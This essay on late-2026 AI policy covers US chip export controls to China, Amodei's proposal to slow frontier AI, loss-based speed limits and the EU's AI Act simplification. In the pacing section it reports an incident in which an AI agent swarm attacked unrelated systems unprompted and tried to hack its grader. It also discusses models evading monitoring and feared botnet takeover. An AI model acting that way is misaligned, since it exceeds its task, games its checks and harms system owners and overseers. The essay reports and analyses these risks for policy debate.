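The US government has followed neither side's advice for long. Its first controls, in 2022, limited both a chip's computing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia then made the H800, which had slower connections, for Chinese buyers, and the government blocked those sales in October 2023. The next permitted chip, the H20, was poor for training but good for inference (running a trained model). Amodei wanted to ban it as well because the newer reasoning models depend heavily on inference.

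The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That May, it also announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days.

The following winter, the administration approved sales of the H200, a chip much more powerful than the H20, though not Nvidia's best. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

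Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China at first. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The US had approved exports by then, as Quaggin (2026) noted in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing, however, was refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for domestic chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

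In August, China admitted the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, and that most had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China reached $2.4 billion in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Amodei's figures imply a price of roughly $20,000 per chip, so those sales would amount to about 120,000 chips, or fewer if the H200 costs more. That is more than twice DeepSeek's reported stock in early 2025, but far fewer than the millions Amodei had in mind.

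On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments and expected no more revenue from them. Huang had resigned days earlier over his relationship with a Chinese executive. She used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The board reinstated him after 11 days. He told the Senate that he had never given her confidential information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

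Beijing's refusals weaken Huang's argument, because selling chips can't make China dependent if its government limits how many its companies buy. He could answer that the United States had already taught Beijing not to trust American supply. The H20 episode supports him, since a buyer that loses access in April and regains it in July has good reason to develop an alternative. The reversals may have had the drawbacks of both policies, allowing enough sales to ease the Chinese shortage but leaving supply too uncertain to discourage investment in Huawei.

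### Licences and bills in December 2026

The main new restriction is the Commerce Department's November rule on data centres abroad, where Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

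The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. By Nvidia's specifications, about 760 H200s would reach it, so the rule covers almost any serious training cluster. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The department now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers. It also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. The effect of the licence requirements will depend on how many licences officials grant.

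Congress has not settled the matter. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) lists Senate proposals to let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. In July, Senator Jim Banks's chip bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was included in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

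The politics favour tighter chip controls. AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for them after Jensen Huang's resignation. Analysts in ChinaTechNews' *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expected the incoming Democratic-led Congress to push for even tighter ones, though the White House wants steady relations with Beijing. Nvidia will now require companies that rent out its chips to verify who uses them and where, and will support congressional efforts to limit chip transfers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

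Getting chip controls enforced may be harder than getting them passed into law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. An administration that wants a trade truce has a reason to grant licences generously, whatever the law permits.

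### Testing both cases

Amodei expected American developers' advantage in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. On the available figures it did, but China's lag in capability hardly changed. He put DeepSeek V3 seven to ten months behind in January 2025, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. Opponents of controls can fairly say that the larger chip advantage has not widened the lead as supporters promised. But their claim that controls spurred China to close the gap also fits poorly with a steady lag. Much of the apparent fall in the lag from years to months comes from early estimates that were too high.

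Anthropic attributes the steady lag to workarounds, and it has good evidence for those involving chips. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Amodei had thought smugglers could hide $1 billion but not $10 billion, and this case alone already exceeds the lower figure. Legal access to chips abroad probably mattered more than smuggling. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips.

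If Chinese developers were using American chips in foreign data centres, the narrow gap is weak evidence that they can do without those chips. The gap is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the controls as "incredibly successful". Amodei underrated the use of foreign data centres in early 2025, when he told Schneider that it was a less immediate concern because the United States could cut off access at any time. He still wanted to stop the practice eventually. The United States did not cut off access until November 2026.

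Chinese executives say they are short of chips. Anthropic reports that leaders of top Chinese developers fear falling further behind because of the shortage, and that one executive at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic chose these quotations, and executives who want to buy Nvidia's chips have a reason to stress their need. Still, the statements deserve some weight, because admitting a shortage is awkward for companies competing for investors and customers. They show that more chips would help, but not how many months of delay the shortage causes.

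Near-term projections for Huawei support the case for controls. An analysis of the two companies' product plans, which Anthropic cites, puts Huawei's total computing output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese investment in chips also began well before the controls, so they can't have caused all of it. But Nvidia is growing so fast that Huawei's output can rise even as it falls relative to Nvidia's, and Huawei could supply a good part of the Chinese market while remaining tiny by comparison. Controls on chipmaking equipment therefore matter more than controls on chips, since they limit how far Huawei can expand to replace Nvidia's sales in China. Banning chip sales while allowing equipment sales would do roughly what Huang warns against.

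The effects of chip controls are hard to judge because they take time to appear. A ban stops new purchases, but a company can keep training models on the chips it already has. DeepSeek released R1 more than two years after the first controls but only 15 months after the government banned the H800, so its chips still reflected the looser rules. Restrictions on rented computing should work faster, because the customer has no chips to keep. But data centres have until February to get licences, and models trained before then will continue to appear for some months.

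The November 2026 reports of a widening lag therefore came too early to show that the rule was working. American measures against distillation were part of the reason for Z.ai's delay. The possible nine-month lag was only a forecast, and it was well within the range that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

Models released in late 2027 will be a much better test. If officials enforce the rule, Chinese developers lose most of their foreign computing, and the lag is still seven or eight months, that will be strong evidence against Anthropic's claim about compute. Its supporters could fairly blame smuggling only if they had evidence of enough smuggling to explain the short lag, since otherwise an undiscovered loophole could excuse any result. A lag of well over a year, with Huawei still producing a few percent of Nvidia's output, would count heavily against the view that controls mainly make Chinese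 developers more efficient. Huang's longer-term warning could still be right in that case. It would look much stronger if a Chinese company trained a model near the frontier on domestic chips alone, or if foreign data centres began replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's.

The safety argument for chip controls needs a separate test. If the lead grows beyond a year but American developers keep releasing models as fast as before, with no new law to slow them, the controls will have widened the lead without achieving the safety benefit that was Amodei's main reason for wanting them.

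## The case for slowing down, made from the same trends

By September 2026, Amodei wanted a longer lead over China and had also asked American AI companies, including his own, to slow down. If models gain abilities faster than people learn to understand and supervise them, understanding and supervision fall further behind every month, which is a reason to slow down regardless of how far behind China is. A lead over China matters because it gives the leader time to slow down without being overtaken.

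The argument compares how fast AI capability grows with how fast oversight improves. Several groups track capability, but no comparable index exists for oversight, so the evidence there is mostly indirect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure, which suggests that testers are struggling to keep up. Lawmakers are even slower. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei wrote that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, but by 2026 were writing most of the code the big AI companies needed.

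### Amodei's September proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

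His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked, without being asked, computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thought an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Similar but milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

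Both reasons depend on the capability trend. The incident is evidence of how some agents behave today, but it supports a forecast of disaster within a year only if progress stays fast. Slower progress would give companies more time to fix the behaviour.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Regulators similarly sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for competitors.

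In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. In the third step, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He stressed that pacing would let companies continue training and making technical progress, but they would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

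In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause like this one made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. He believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment.

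This answer works well for laboratory research but less well for everything else. Laws, trained evaluators and channels to Beijing take years to build, and a government could have started on them in 2023 without a capable model to study. Amodei's complaint about Treebeard suggests that he now wishes they were in place.

### Support, and calls for stronger limits

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, both responded favourably. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House reached an agreement with the industry, the Accord on Super Intelligence, that advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

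Others wanted more than Amodei did. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, wants a slowdown now. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, three of its researchers, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), argued that a slowdown is needed because companies can't yet align or control their models reliably, their security is inadequate, and society isn't ready for AI that improves itself. They would limit the discovery of better training methods as well as the training of better models.

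The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei is too optimistic and asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). In November, Amodei again rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. His critics think the evidence already justifies much more caution.

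### How much faster progress has become

The longest useful record is Epoch AI's index, on which the best models without step-by-step reasoning gained six points a year. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated it at 90 percent. The date and size depend on how one fits the trend lines, but both analyses found that the rate of progress roughly doubled.

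Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) checked the result more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, then compared how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures: the index itself, a combined mathematics score, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best. Reasoning models had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

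Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that did show faster progress draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warned that abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly. Amodei's fears concern programming and hacking more than skills such as legal judgement, so faster progress in easily checked skills alone still supports him.

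A straight line at 14 points a year is faster progress than before, but it is steady. The public scores don't show the more recent and more dramatic speedup that Amodei described. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the top score went from 150 to 162.5, about 15 points a year. No model released in the following seven weeks beat Fable 5. If progress became drastically faster in the summer of 2026, it did so in models that were unreleased at the time or in ways that the index does not capture.

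METR had the access to look for this inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its comparison period and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

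Epoch AI's public scores give a similar figure. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Fable 5. Anthropic began the later period three points behind OpenAI and ended it ahead, so some of the faster rise was catching up, which can happen without the frontier moving any faster.

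Even so, METR's estimate changed expectations. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times, which put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 some company will have AI researchers good enough to replace its whole human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. These forecasts moved by a year or more because of one estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3, so they may well move again.

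### A speed limit based on loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to base a rule on the trend. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss and suggested that all developers use the measure. Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published "in awhile".

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and the training method rewards success. Loss measures how well the pretrained model predicts text that was not in its training data. For each token, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, which would be zero if every prediction were perfect.

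Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A loss of 0.70 means a perplexity of about two, so on average the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Pachocki considers loss fundamental because he thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict, and that the other methods put that intelligence to use.

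OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to the results. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, though he did not know which ones. He also expected the main methods of auditing models to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of when people are testing them. That drop in loss would have taken 11 months at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one, leaving very little time to develop better audits.

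But the sevenfold figure does not mean that AI became useful seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining, so ability improved quickly even in the early period, when loss fell slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

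Developers could agree on a test text and a limit on how low their models' loss on it may go. Each would watch the loss fall during a training run and stop at the limit. The limit would stay in place until researchers reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring models, and then developers would set a lower one. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Loss has one clear advantage over training compute as the basis for such a rule. A more efficient method can make a model much better without using more compute, but the model's loss will still fall.

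Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the proposal a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he also saw three drawbacks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), sets out these drawbacks with his figures.

Kaplan's first objection was that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability they score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

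In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. A limit on loss might therefore halve the pace of progress at most. If the same share applied to closed models, which Ivanov was unsure about, the top score would still gain about seven points a year, slightly more than it did before reasoning models. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would also presumably work harder on everything else.

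Kaplan also objects to that extra work because he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on loss alone could push companies from pretraining into reinforcement learning, the riskier stage. Larsen and colleagues thought today's pretrained models might already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, the limit would not prevent what Amodei fears most.

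Kaplan also thought that developers could easily game the measure by making a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss as soon as a Z appears, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler changes to the training data or the training goal would be harder to judge. The researchers wanted auditors who could read a company's training code and retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities.

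Companies can also get different numbers without cheating. Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, and that shorter pieces are easier to predict. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 700 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. A limit based on loss per token would stop the second company long before the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues thought an outside body could fairly easily prepare a shared test text.

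The hardest problem to fix is that companies could spend the time under the limit finding better ways to train, a concern of Anthropic's that Lorica (2026) summarised in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. This would build up a stock of unused methods, which researchers call an overhang, and progress could jump once somebody lifted or broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues pointed out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. They still supported the proposal, since a delay is worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good.

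These objections defeat a limit on loss alone, but few of them defeat Pachocki's proposal, because he wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements" and had himself named the problem of progress outside pretraining. Kaplan wanted developers to track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly overlaps with that list, giving figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. The oversight figures are the most valuable, because the case for slowing down depends on a comparison that requires them.

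### China, verification and the companies' motives

President Trump answered the call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins with AI wins". Amodei accepts much of the premise. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the chip controls while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the estimates he uses, from Epoch AI and CAISI, put the American lead at seven or eight months. A full year's delay would use up that lead if China did not slow at all. He therefore needs chip controls that lengthen the lead, some restraint from Beijing, or a much shorter delay than the one he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Slower American progress might also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much. In September the White House took steps to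 set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it, but a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds.

Trump's answer also assumes that the winner stays in control of what it has built. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asked why anyone should expect the American government to control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. He also asked which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. Advocates of racing need answers to these questions as much as Amodei does, because a country gains little from leading in a technology that nobody controls.

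Verification is a problem even among American companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of what outside evaluators can do and what companies can keep from the public. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That concern is fair, but the openness it limits is also what makes a slowdown credible. Kaplan published the loss curve a month later, which suggests that companies can release more than they first think.

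Chinese models would generally be harder to check, but outsiders can measure the loss of some of them more easily than that of closed American models. Anyone can measure an open-weight model's loss if its developer also releases the version from before reinforcement learning, and Ivanov's comparison relied on such models. This check is possible only after release, so it can't detect a model that a company or government keeps private. Overhang makes this worse, because a Chinese developer outside the agreement could steal and use methods that American companies had agreed to leave unused.

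Critics of the industry suspect the companies' motives. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint limit on better models could look like such an agreement. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". David Sacks, who disagrees with these critics on most other issues, also rejected an exemption.

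A shared limit on capability would let the companies earn money from existing models for longer and spend less on the next ones, without fear that a competitor would overtake them. But it would restrict the leader first, while companies further behind could keep improving until they reached it, so Anthropic would give up part of its advantage over OpenAI, Google and smaller American developers. Embedded evaluators also bring costs and embarrassment to a company that accepts them alone, as Anthropic did.

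A law would answer the antitrust objection better than an exemption, because the companies would be following a common rule and wouldn't need to agree on one among themselves. It would also let elected officials set the pace, which answers Karpf's question. In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. But Congress had not attempted a comprehensive AI law when Amodei made his first proposal. The period covered by his forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet ends between March and September 2027.

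## Europe's lag and the simplification of the AI Act

The European Union is far behind the United States and China in AI, so it has no lead to protect or to use for safety work. Its politicians argue about why, and many blame European rules, including the AI Act. This 2024 law regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, and puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. In July 2026, after two years of argument about competitiveness, the EU delayed some of the Act's main duties and softened others.

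### Models, money and chips

A count of models comes up often in this argument. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026) wrote in *AI power play* that the United States had produced 40 foundation models, China 15 and all of Europe three, and that the EU was losing on nearly every key metric except regulation. The same numbers appear in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), but there they cover only 2024. France produced all three European models. Stanford's count also includes systems other than foundation models (the large general models behind chatbots), such as AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems.

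Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are highly cited. A model counts for a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. A specialised model with few users counts as much as the best chatbot. Stanford HAI warns that the list may miss models from countries that get less coverage.

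The totals depend heavily on the date of the count. The 2025 edition listed 61 notable models worldwide for 2024. A year later, after Epoch AI had updated its database, Stanford HAI listed 98 for the same year. The new edition lists 50 models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and two from Europe, one French and one British. Stanford HAI says output fell in every major region, although a comparison of the two editions would suggest that American and Chinese output had risen. Its *Research and Development* (2026), a web summary of the same chapter, gives 59 models for the United States and 35 for China.

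The count may also understate European work. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Stanford HAI lists its models under Google. The list for 2025 has 12 models from Google and one from Britain, so most of DeepMind's work presumably counts as American. Even with ten more models, Europe would still be far behind China.

Europe, including Britain, attracted $20.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025, 7 percent more than the year before, according to Stanford HAI. That was about a fourteenth of the American total but well above China's, although Europe produced only a fifteenth as many notable models as China. The investment figures come from Quid, which adds up venture capital and other private financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They leave out Chinese state funds and what large technology companies spend from their own revenue, so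 they are a poor guide to what models a region can afford to train.

The Federal Reserve (2025) put the EU's share of AI supercomputer capacity at 4.8 percent in July 2025, compared with 74 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China. These shares are based on Epoch AI's catalogue of known chip clusters, which covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The shares will be wrong if companies are more secretive in some regions than in others. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes a share of roughly 5 percent for Europe as a whole and projects that it will rise to 8 percent in 2028 before dropping back.

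The broadest measure is productivity. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, compared output per hour of work in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. The EU had reached 95 percent of the American level by 1995 but has since fallen below 80 percent. Draghi attributed most of the divergence to the technology sector, without which European productivity would have grown about as fast as American productivity over the past two decades. The gap reflects what Europe lost by missing the internet boom. AI was too new to affect it much, but Draghi used the gap to warn that Europe could miss the next boom as well.

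### From Draghi's report to the Digital Omnibus

Draghi partly blamed regulation, complaining that Europe kept adding regulatory burdens that weigh most on small companies. He counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. But he also found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, that European savings rarely reach young companies, and that national borders still divide the market. Nearly a third of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad. His main remedy was an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year.

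The Commission, which proposes EU laws, began with investment. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 included up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a goal of at least tripling Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission treated the AI Act mostly as a law that companies needed help to follow, and promised them a service desk.

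In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, due to take effect that August, and for high-risk systems, due a year later. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules endangered European AI developers and the use of AI in the rest of industry. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period.

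In September, Draghi asked to pause only the next stage of the rules, on high-risk systems, until people understood its drawbacks. He thought the first rules had taken effect without major trouble, and that a code of practice had made model developers' responsibilities clearer. Two months later, the European Commission largely adopted his position. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would delay the high-risk duties but leave those on general-purpose models in place.

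Europe's lag helped make the political case for simplifying the AI Act, but the law itself does not cite it as a reason. The introductory paragraphs of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Omnibus, mention competitiveness but give no count of models, investment total or share of computing capacity. They justify the delay on the grounds that standards bodies and national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected.

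The high-risk duties would have been hard to meet on time even if Europe had led the world in AI, because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it has to interpret general requirements itself and risk a regulator disagreeing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

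### What the EU delayed, narrowed and kept

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The text entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply.

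| Duty | Earlier date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A supervised test environment ("sandbox") in every country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
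| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on when standards were ready, with the dates in the table as the latest possible. Legislators made those dates fixed, so if the standards bodies miss another deadline, only another EU law can postpone the duties again.

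The Omnibus also narrows several duties. Companies must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, and so falls outside the high-risk rules, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Most of the Act no longer applies to machinery, which the EU's machinery law covers instead, though the Commission must add comparable AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Companies that have recently outgrown the EU's definition of small and medium-sized businesses get the simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines that those businesses already had.

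Other parts of the Act survived or grew stronger. The original bans, in force since February 2025, remain, as do the duties on general-purpose models, including the stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, gained sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on companies that obstruct it.

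The delay exempts more systems from the high-risk duties, because those duties don't apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Under the original dates, a credit-scoring system first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply. Now its developer can keep selling it to banks indefinitely, as long as the design stays much the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns.

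### Objections to the simplification

In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the plans for the wider Digital Omnibus, which also covered data protection. They called the plans the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history, and argued that the Commission was giving in to large technology companies and had gathered too little evidence from the people the rules protect. The Socialist, liberal and Green groups in Parliament also objected to leaked drafts.

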